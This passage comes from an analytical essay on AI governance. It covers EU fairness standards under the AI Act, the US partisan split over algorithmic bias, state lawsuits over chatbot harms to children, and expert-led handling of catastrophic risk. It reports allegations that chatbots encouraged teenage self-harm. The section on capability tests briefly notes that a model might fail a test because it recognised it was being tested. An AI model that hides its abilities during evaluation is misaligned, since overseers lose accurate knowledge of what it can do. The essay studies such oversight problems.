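The European Union has most explicitly taken the third step, the handover to specialists. Its AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, policing and access to essential services. Under Article 9, as Fry describes it, a provider must identify risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate how likely they are, and adopt measures that strike "an appropriate balance". The Act doesn't specify what balance is appropriate or how far error rates may differ between women and men. Technical standards are supposed to supply such details.

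The EU has legislated for products this way since 1985. Lawmakers set "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards bodies. This is sensible for machinery, because nearly everyone agrees that a machine should not injure its operator, and engineers know more than legislators about how to prevent it. It suits fundamental rights less well, because people who all oppose discrimination can still disagree about which row of the table above is fair, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

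For AI, the drafting falls to a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards organisations. Their existing technical report on bias, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), describes four fairness metrics (equalized odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality) but does not settle which to use. The score in the worked example would pass on equality of opportunity, because it flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups. It would fail on demographic parity, which compares the share of each whole group that is flagged, because it flags half of group A and a fifth of group B. A company free to choose among the four metrics has a reasonable chance of finding one that its product passes.

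How much control elected institutions keep over this work is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting and that the public couldn't find out whom the experts worked for. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025. In its reply, the European Commission called standardisation a private activity, "market driven and consensus-based". Seven of its officials follow the committee as non-voting observers. The Commission may not interfere with a draft's technical content as long as the draft meets the legal requirements. It had earlier told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

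The Commission still has some control over the standards. It requests them, receives a report every six months that must cover who took part, and can refuse to endorse the result. National governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard even after the Commission endorses it. These checks are good at catching a standard that contradicts the Act, but they are much weaker where the Act does not settle a question, such as which fairness metric to use, because several incompatible standards could all comply with it.

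Delay has also made it harder for objections to change a standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an emergency procedure that lets the two bodies skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation goes well, and hold any comments for the next version. CEN and CENELEC call this exceptional and temporary, and the consultation is still open to all their national members and to interested groups. But an objector could make a good argument in time and still have no effect on the version that companies first rely on.

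### How compliance closes the question

A standard gains its legal force when the European Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a system which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers, as the Commission explains in its request for the standards. A company can prove compliance in other ways, but following the standard is the safest. The presumption changes what an injured person has to argue about. A rejected job applicant may think that the software treated her unfairly, but the company can reply that it followed the standard, and the two sides then argue about whether it did.

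EN 18286, the first such standard, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. It sets out the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI needs, including its governance and documentation. The standard on bias is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) recommends harmonised standards because they "help turn regulation into usable engineering practice". Investigators will need good records when something goes wrong, but a company can keep excellent records of a decision about fairness that its customers would reject if asked.

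Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, see this as the direction of EU policy as a whole. They compared the AI Act with the ethics guidelines an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019 and the 2025 voluntary code for general-purpose AI models. The 2019 group warned that no code could replace ethical reasoning and wanted the people affected to take part. Under the 2025 code, companies document their models, record test results and define their own criteria for acceptable risk. Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that this moves ethical and political debate into technical compliance, where legitimacy comes from "procedural precision rather than public deliberation".

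The comparison is suggestive, but part of the contrast comes from the kinds of text being compared. Ethics guidelines tend to be more reflective than a compliance code, whoever writes them. The EU also settled some questions politically. Legislators, whom voters can remove, publicly decided to ban some practices, such as social scoring, and chose which uses of AI count as high-risk. The EU treated as technical the question of how much bias is too much in a system the law permits.

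A committee's slow progress on technical standards helped to decide which job applicants the AI Act would protect, and politicians were soon arguing about that question again. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and the preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late standards as one of the reasons. Soares (2026) had explained in April, in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that the Act doesn't apply to most systems already on the market unless their makers change them significantly, so hiring software sold before the new deadline of December 2027 may escape it indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called this a loophole.

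The European case also counts against a simple version of the claim about visibility. Biased risk scores and the Dutch benefits scandal had made this kind of harm notorious, with named victims, well before the Act passed, but the EU still sent much of the question to a standards committee.

### When measurement starts the argument

Audits supplied the evidence in two of the best-known disputes about AI bias, over COMPAS and over the face-analysis programs tested in Gender Shades, although critics of technical framing can make measurement itself sound like the problem. Ulnicane and Aden credit such audits with raising awareness of bias, and several of the policy documents they studied cite ProPublica's findings on COMPAS.

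Measurement also kept the COMPAS argument going. Because ProPublica published its data, Chouldechova could check both sides' figures and show that the two sides were using different definitions of fairness. After that, nobody could honestly call a risk score "unbiased" without explaining in which sense. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded more generally that, outside a few special cases, critics can find a natural ground for calling any risk score biased. So when a standards committee settles on one metric, its opponents can use the others to challenge it.

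An audit and a compliance test can use the same metric for different purposes. ProPublica's reporters chose their own metric, published the result for each group and gave the vendor no legal protection if its product did well. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows the standard gains a legal presumption in its favour. Corporate Europe Observatory is still asking for the minutes of the meetings where experts draft the rules. If the standards required companies to publish their error rates for each group, a rejected applicant could use those figures to start a dispute, whereas a certificate of compliance gives her much less evidence.

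## Why bias split the American parties and injuries to children did not

Europe largely left the question of how much bias to allow in software to a standards committee, but in the United States it became a fight between the parties. American officials of both parties have, however, acted against the companies involved in injuries to children who used chatbots. Both harms have known victims, so visibility alone can't explain why only bias split the parties.

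### One word for two complaints

Joe Biden's administration used "bias" to mean discrimination against people already at a disadvantage. In October 2022 it published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five non-binding principles that included protection from algorithmic discrimination. A year later Biden signed an executive order (a president's instruction to federal agencies) on AI. AGORA, a policy database, lists mitigating algorithmic discrimination among the order's aims in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, alongside privacy and help with labour disruption. Biden also tied AI policy to "equity", a word that many Republicans heard as a demand for racial preferences. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

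Conservatives also had a complaint, that chatbots leaned left. They had said this about ChatGPT since early 2023, but the example people remembered came from Google's Gemini in February 2024. When users asked for pictures of historical people, Gemini drew black and Asian people as America's founders, popes and German soldiers of 1943. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from drawing people. Google said it had tuned the program to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong.

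Nobody lost a job or was refused a loan because of Google's pictures. But anyone could see the mistake in seconds, whereas ProPublica had needed thousands of records to find the gap in COMPAS scores. Google had also made the mistake while trying to avoid leaving people out, so its critics could argue that efforts against discrimination made AI inaccurate.

Trump adopted this argument in a July 2025 executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order describes the Gemini pictures without naming Google, and attributes them to "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), the American term for programmes meant to include under-represented groups. Its definition of DEI in AI covers building in concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Biden's officials would have used those concepts to explain where bias comes from, but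 Trump's order treats them as the bias. The definition also covers discrimination by race or sex, so both presidents claimed to oppose discrimination but disagreed about who suffers from it.

The order does less than its title suggests. It covers only the language models that federal agencies buy, and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. Vendors can meet part of the requirement by disclosing the standing instructions they give a model or the results of their tests. Agencies can make exceptions for national security. A vendor that breaks the terms may have to pay for removing its model, but the order sets no measure of neutrality that vendors could use to check whether they comply.

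On the same day, the White House published its AI Action Plan. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) records a recommendation that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, remove references to DEI, misinformation and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is a voluntary guide for companies, and was about as technical as any document American AI policy had produced. The plan did not ask NIST to drop bias altogether, but removing the references could still have had legal effects, because Colorado had made the framework part of a company's defence under its new discrimination law.

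### Colorado's discrimination law

Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in May 2024. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as the use of AI that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours a person or group. Companies that made or used software for important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans, would have to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination.

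The parties were already divided, though not cleanly. *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), from the Colorado business news site The Sum & Substance, reported that about half a dozen Democrats joined most Republicans in voting against the bill in the House. In the Senate, only six Republicans and one Democrat opposed it. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor, who had made his money in internet companies, signed the bill. In a letter quoted by The Colorado Sun (2024), he welcomed the aim of preventing discrimination but worried about the effect on an important industry. The state attorney general's office had the opposite worry, that the bill contained too few guardrails. These arguments were about cost and growth, and hardly at all about whether the law favoured one race over another.

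Trump made that argument in another order in December 2025. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) singled out the Colorado law and warned that it "may even force AI models to produce false results". The order quotes the law's phrase "differential treatment or impact" but leaves out the word "unlawful" before it. It also told the US attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration judged onerous.

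The charge about false results has some merit. If two groups repay loans at different rates, a lender that must approve them equally often may have to adjust an accurate score. But the charge leaves out the word "unlawful". Colorado required reasonable care to avoid unlawful results, which is less than requiring equal ones. Existing discrimination law already decides which unequal results are unlawful, and it often lets a company justify a practice by showing a business need.

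xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026), it argued that the state was forcing developers to build official opinions into their products, in breach of the constitutional right to free speech. The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on 24 April, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted. Its own argument was about equal protection. Colorado made companies prevent unintended disparities between groups, it said, yet exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, who runs the department's civil rights division, described the law as making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

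The exemption does exist, but it was for widening a pool of applicants or customers, and the Justice Department's description of it as a carve-out for "discriminatory algorithms" is hostile. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had described the December order as part of an effort to advance AI without protecting communities of colour. So each side accused the other of leaving people exposed to discrimination.

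Colorado repealed and replaced its law in May 2026. Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May and passed it by much wider margins than the original, and Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, think the state was probably responding to the lawsuit and the federal order. That pressure surely sped up the process, but Polis had asked for changes on the day he signed the original, and legislators had spent much of 2025 failing to agree on them.

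Under the new law, a company must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's part in it. That person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The new law no longer includes the duties to prevent discrimination, assess impacts annually and report discrimination to the attorney general (Jones Walker, *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone*, 2026).

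Levi and Ghaemmaghami write that the replacement avoids any mention of discrimination. This is slightly overstated, because the legislature's summary describes a section on dividing fault between the maker and the user of software in lawsuits under existing discrimination law. The bigger loss is that no company has to check whether its software rejects some groups more often, which the old law's assessments could have revealed. A rejected applicant will learn more about her own case than before, but somebody outside the company will have to collect and compare cases to find a pattern, as the lawyer in the Dutch benefits scandal did.

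The replacement law may not survive either. Colorado adopted the detailed rules on 19 November, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that a federal court order restricts enforcement. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until about 17 December, to ask the court to block the law, and the state attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

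### From two families to nine states

Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of talking to one of its companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend, partner or fictional character. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT.

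Both families had transcripts of the chatbot conversations, which a parent can read aloud. A transcript shows what the chatbot said, but it is much weaker evidence that the chatbot caused the death, because a teenager in despair may have many troubles. OpenAI denied causing Adam Raine's death and argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Garcia, Matthew Raine and an anonymous mother from Texas testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the hearing. The next month he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors.

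States moved faster than Congress. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, and National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) lists others in New York, Colorado, Oregon, Georgia and Nebraska. Georgia and Nebraska have Republican governors, and the other four states have Democratic ones. Laws against algorithmic discrimination did not spread across party lines in this way.

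State attorneys general, most of whom are elected, then took up the issue. Kentucky sued Character.AI's owner early in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot. On 1 June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide.

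Later that month a group of states led by New York and California subpoenaed OpenAI, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. The company told Fortune (2026) that it took the concerns seriously and would respond "constructively".

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to the Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, the states allege that OpenAI broke consumer protection law by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and that the product is a public nuisance. They want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works.

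Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. In August it introduced a version for teenagers with stronger limits on conversations about suicide and sex, so some of the allegations may concern a product that has since changed. The states answer that extra safeguards don't prove the chatbot is now safe enough.

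Some of the suits go beyond harm to children. Arkansas also asked for limits on self-improving models, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*, and Idaho's lawyers wrote of a "plausible threat of civilizational collapse". These states are using law written to protect shoppers from false claims to complain about catastrophic risk.

Republican and Democratic officials are pursuing the same company over the same kind of harm, but mostly in separate groups. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, as is Florida's, while Democrats led the June investigation.

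### Agreement about the victim

One explanation is that people agree on who the victim is when a chatbot harms a child, but disagree when software is biased. Nobody in either party dismisses the harm to Sewell Setzer by pointing to another child who was wronged more. On bias, the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation worries about black Americans whom software turns down, while Trump's Justice Department worries about people who lose out when a company corrects for race.

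Colorado is a fairly good test because the same legislators voted on both subjects in the same month. Polis signed a chatbot law on 29 May 2026, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) lists the votes on it.

| Colorado law | House, for–against | Senate, for–against |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on algorithmic discrimination (2024) | 41–22 | 28–7 |
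| Replacement without the duty to prevent discrimination (2026) | 57–6 | 34–1 |
| Chatbot safety (2026) | 42–22 | 24–11 |

Agreement about the victim did not make the chatbot bill easy to pass. It divided legislators much more than the replacement for the discrimination law did, and about a third of each chamber opposed it. Democrats held 43 of the 65 House seats and 23 of the 35 Senate seats, so the totals look rather like a party vote, though they don't show how each party voted. Healthier Colorado (2026), a group that supported the bill, called the votes bipartisan, and one of the four main sponsors was a Republican. The opposition came even though the bill was meant to protect children and Colorado had a victim of its own, Juliana Peralta, who was 13 when she died and whose parents had sued Character.AI's owner eight months earlier.

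The bill's opponents probably objected to its requirements. Operators must estimate users' ages, stop their chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors, and give parents control over settings. A legislator can pity a grieving family and still think that age checks invade privacy, or that the state shouldn't decide what a chatbot may say.

The replacement law helps the same people as the 2024 law, those whom software turns down for a job or a flat. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) presents them as people who deserve to know why they were rejected and to have a chance to correct mistakes. Nearly all legislators voted to protect applicants as consumers with unexplained rejections, while far fewer had voted to protect them as members of groups that software disfavours.

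Legislators also cut the law's costs for companies, so the new description may not be the only reason the bill passed. They removed the risk programmes and yearly assessments that companies had complained about most. Lisa Frizell, the Republican leader in the state Senate, told CBS News, in *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle* (2026), that the old law had driven technology businesses away. She didn't mention DEI. One interview is thin evidence, but it fits the record from 2024, when opponents also talked about business. Agreement about the victim seems to make a harm easy to condemn, but it seems to do much less to win support for a bill that costs somebody money.

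### Older quarrels

The national split over AI bias is easier to explain by the older conflict over race and fairness. Americans had argued about affirmative action for decades, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ended racial preferences in most university admissions. By the time AI bias became a national issue, each party already had a position on race and fairness that it could apply. Republicans who had never thought about lending software could choose a side based on the word "equity".

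The order of events supports this. In Colorado in 2024, a bill about discrimination still won some Republican votes. The president and his Justice Department attacked the law on ideological grounds later, and no new case of a person hurt by biased software prompted them. The Gemini pictures had already given them their best example, but only an existing quarrel about DEI connects those pictures to the Colorado law, since the pictures came from an image generator and the law was about lending, hiring and other important decisions.

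Child safety, by contrast, became part of the dispute over social media, in which the parties were already allies. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a package of bills on children's safety online. Hawley and Blumenthal had both spent years attacking social media companies before they extended their criticism to chatbots. Conservatives who distrust big technology companies also have their own reasons to support protections for children. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes a camp of religious and populist sceptics who worry about families, workers and the power of a small elite, and whose proposals include limiting minors' access to chatbots.

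*An America First Federal AI Framework*, from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, asks Congress to separate protections such as child safety from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". For chatbots, the institute wants age verification, a ban on conversations about self-harm with minors, and a duty to report dangerous conversations to parents and the authorities. It therefore accepts strict rules for AI companies, including rules about what a chatbot may say, but objects to rules that it associates with the left.

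In 2019, before the chatbot era, Elijah Cummings, the Democrat who chaired the House Oversight Committee, and Jim Jordan, its senior Republican, both wanted limits on police use of face recognition. Cummings stressed its mistakes with black faces, and Jordan stressed government surveillance. They agreed even though racial bias was part of the complaint, because Jordan could support limits without taking a side on race. Whether a harm is tied to an older conflict therefore explains the parties' response better than the subject of the harm does. This explanation also fits the weight that Jacobson and colleagues gave to the existing policy field.

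This explanation is too easy to apply after the event. Child safety could also have become a partisan issue, since Americans argue fiercely about parents' rights and what schools may teach. If chatbots had first made news by discussing gender with teenagers, the parties might now be divided over them. Politicians and campaigners have some choice about which existing dispute they connect a harm to, and a full explanation would also cover why they choose as they do.

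### What the courts add

Lawsuits helped make the chatbot injuries political. They gave reporters a named family, a defendant and quotations. They also let officials act without a new law, since an attorney general can sue under a decades-old consumer protection law and doesn't have to persuade a majority to back age checks or defend every detail of a bill. A Republican who dislikes regulation can comfortably argue in such a suit that a company lied to parents.

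But bias claims have gone to court too, so lawsuits can't explain why only bias split the parties. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools had helped employers reject him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge let the age discrimination claim also go forward on behalf of other applicants. Like Garcia's case, Mobley's has a named plaintiff and a named company, but it has had far less effect in Congress.

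The Colorado lawsuit made the conflict more partisan. The company sued the state, so a federal administration that opposed the law could join the company's side. In the chatbot cases, the states are suing the company. If Florida had passed a strict chatbot law and OpenAI had challenged it on free speech grounds, officials would have had to choose between protecting children and protecting speech, and Republicans might well have divided.

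Litigation can also take an issue out of politics, as it did for a time in the case of the woman strip-searched by Chicago police. In January 2026 Character.AI's owner and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with several families, including hers. A settlement compensates a family without a verdict on whether the chatbot was to blame. The states' lawsuits keep that question before the public, at least until the states settle too.

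### Where child safety still divides

The main dispute over child safety is now whether Congress or the states should write the rules. Many AI companies and their allies want Congress to replace state AI laws with a single national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, partly because senators feared it would weaken state laws that protect children.

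Trump's December order appears to treat child safety differently from other AI issues. It tells his advisers to draft a law overriding state AI laws, but not "otherwise lawful" ones on child safety. That exemption applies only to the draft. The order's sections on lawsuits and broadband money don't include it, so the administration could still sue a state over a chatbot law, though that would be odd while Republican attorneys general are suing OpenAI.

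It is also unclear what counts as a child-safety law. Colorado's chatbot law requires operators to have a protocol for users of any age who mention suicide, and to tell all users that they are talking to AI. A company could argue that only the sections about minors qualify for the exemption. The American Conservative reports that the right's technology enthusiasts strongly support federal override. The sceptics would lose a lot from an override, since much of what they have won so far is in state law.

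Democrats also disagree among themselves. In October 2025, California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the state's companion chatbot law and, on the same day, vetoed a stricter bill. That bill would have kept children away from companion chatbots unless the companies could show that certain harms were not foreseeable. He thought it might ban minors from using such products altogether. Democratic legislators introduced both bills, and grieving parents supported them.

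Congress had still not settled any of this by October 2026. That month Kris Kobach, the attorney general of Kansas, said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation.

Meanwhile, parts of child safety are becoming technical. Colorado requires chatbot operators to send the attorney general a yearly report on their safeguards. He can also require any other metrics he thinks necessary to tell whether the safeguards work, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Someone must decide how many conversations about self-harm a filter may miss before it counts as a failure. Parents would surely have views on that number, but they are much less likely to hear about it than about a lawsuit.

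## How catastrophic risk was assigned to experts

Long before anyone in Colorado had to decide how many conversations about self-harm a chatbot's filter could miss, specialists were making similar decisions about catastrophic risk. That risk was well publicized. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was front-page news, although no accident had prompted it.

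Governments reacted quickly. According to Critch, Britain's 2021 AI strategy treated the technology as purely beneficial. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that the government then changed its approach in response to a sense of crisis and a perceived threat to humanity. In November 2023 it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable models. The main practical results were a scientific report on the dangers of AI models and institutes that could test models but not forbid companies to release them.

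Governments had good reason to ask specialists, since a minister can't tell unaided whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), itself written by specialists, lists dozens of technical problems whose solution would help governments. But it also warns against relying only on technical fixes for problems that are often about values, and mentions a lack of democratic oversight as one of the pitfalls.

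### Computing thresholds

The simplest instrument counts the arithmetic operations that a company uses to train a model. A common estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to improve it. Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (the numbers are invented). The training takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

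The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The invented model would fall under these rules. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report only on models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological data. Later laws in California and New York also use 10^26. The invented model's training took less than a fifth of that many operations.

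Legislators and officials set these compute thresholds on expert advice, and the European Commission can change the EU's. But no experiment shows that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. A lower threshold covers more dangerous models but also burdens more companies whose models are harmless, so whoever sets it has to decide whether missing a dangerous model is worse than regulating a harmless one.

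*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. A researcher at a European think tank described attempts by industry to raise the EU's threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. In 15 of the interviews, experts said companies shape American policy through agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions policymakers consider. Most did not think companies had already captured American policy, and Wei and colleagues invited nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews are better evidence that companies tried to influence policy than that they succeeded.

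The numbers have also become outdated. Biden's officials set the threshold at 10^26 operations, more than any model then known had taken to train. Three years later, a leading developer could build much more capable models without reaching it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on figures the company disclosed.

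### Capability tests

A more direct approach is to test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through the steps of making a pathogen. In an uplift study, researchers give some volunteers the model and others only the internet, then compare their results. Suppose 10% of the volunteers without the model complete a dangerous task, compared with 20% of those with it. The model has doubled the success rate, but somebody still has to decide whether that is too much, given how harmful the task is and what else the model is good for.

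The tests are also better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that fails a task might have succeeded with better instructions or tools, or it might have recognised that it was being tested. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

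Companies run many of the tests themselves, and outsiders who take part usually work under conditions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe much of what was missing, but outsiders can't check the redacted evidence as they could check ProPublica's data on COMPAS. METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

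### Company frameworks

The companies that build the most capable models mostly decided for themselves what should follow from a test result. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. A framework lists dangerous abilities, defines levels for each, and states which safeguards the company must have before it trains or releases a model at that level. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such documents and state in them which risks they would consider intolerable.

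The most important value judgement in a safety framework is often a definition. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The death of one teenager after months of talking to a chatbot falls outside that definition, however strong the evidence. Other OpenAI policies covered such cases, but the strictest procedures were for disasters that had never happened. In 2025 OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under this framework, which had previously listed it alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks.

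OpenAI has since criticised the arrangement. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote that leading developers "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks" and asked Congress for binding requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes how the company had already offered a full federal framework in June 2026, when Washington was looking for one. Congress can rewrite or ignore the proposal, but a developer's list of questions is now a natural starting point for legislators.

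### Institutes and a scientific report

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own, inside NIST, the same week. Both institutes test models, sometimes before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. They choose which dangers to look for, but in 2025 their governments narrowed the range they can choose from.

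Britain's institute had already shifted its focus away from bias when it became the AI Security Institute that February. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. These changes were moves towards securitisation because they redefined the institutes' subject as a threat from hostile states and criminals. Officials usually handle such threats with more secrecy and less partisan argument than other government business.

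The American case is an odd example, though, because Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained when he announced the change that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He wanted fewer restrictions on companies, not emergency measures. In both countries, the security label mainly determined which harms each country's institute would leave out. Dropping bias probably also made the work easier to defend, since bias, unlike biological weapons, already divided the parties in the United States.

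The Bletchley governments also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, leads about 100 experts who summarise the evidence on general-purpose AI, and about 30 countries nominate advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations, so its main value judgement is what to include. The first full edition, in January 2025, covered bias, jobs and the environment as well as weapons and loss of control. The second, in February 2026, concentrated on risks from AI's most advanced abilities and had no separate section on bias.

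### The EU code of practice

The European Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice on what companies should do about "systemic risk". About a thousand participants from companies, universities and campaign groups commented on it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can more easily show that it complies with the AI Act.

In the first draft, from November 2024, the experts listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside loss of control. By the third draft, in March 2025, they had moved discrimination to a second list of risks that companies only had to consider. Companies would always have to assess four other risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the code was narrowing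 a law they had passed.

The final code of July 2025 keeps the four compulsory dangers. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so they can't simply ignore discrimination. But each company judges whether its model poses one of these other risks, while it can't dismiss biological weapons as irrelevant.

The experts had a reasonable defence. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, while even simple software can discriminate, and the Act has separate rules for hiring and lending systems. The EU has postponed those rules to December 2027, even though discrimination has known victims. Meanwhile, companies already have duties on dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. Handing catastrophic risk to experts kept it out of party politics, but the EU did not neglect it.

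### Six hearings in the Senate

American legislators did discuss these dangers in public. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach concludes that people from the technology industry overwhelmingly dominated the hearings, but her list of witnesses is more mixed. Eight worked for technology companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and she classes five more as partly or formerly in the industry. The other eight were four academics, three media executives and an election official from New Hampshire.

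More strikingly, nobody on the list testified as a person whom AI had injured, although the media executives had a grievance because AI companies were using their articles. At the hearing on chatbots in September 2025, three parents testified about such injuries.

Leach grouped the testimony and the senators' remarks by theme and found three shared assumptions: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead because they carry American values. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimated the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Senators also repeated some of the witnesses' claims without the caveats. Altman hoped that AI would one day help to cure cancer but said that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive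 uses".

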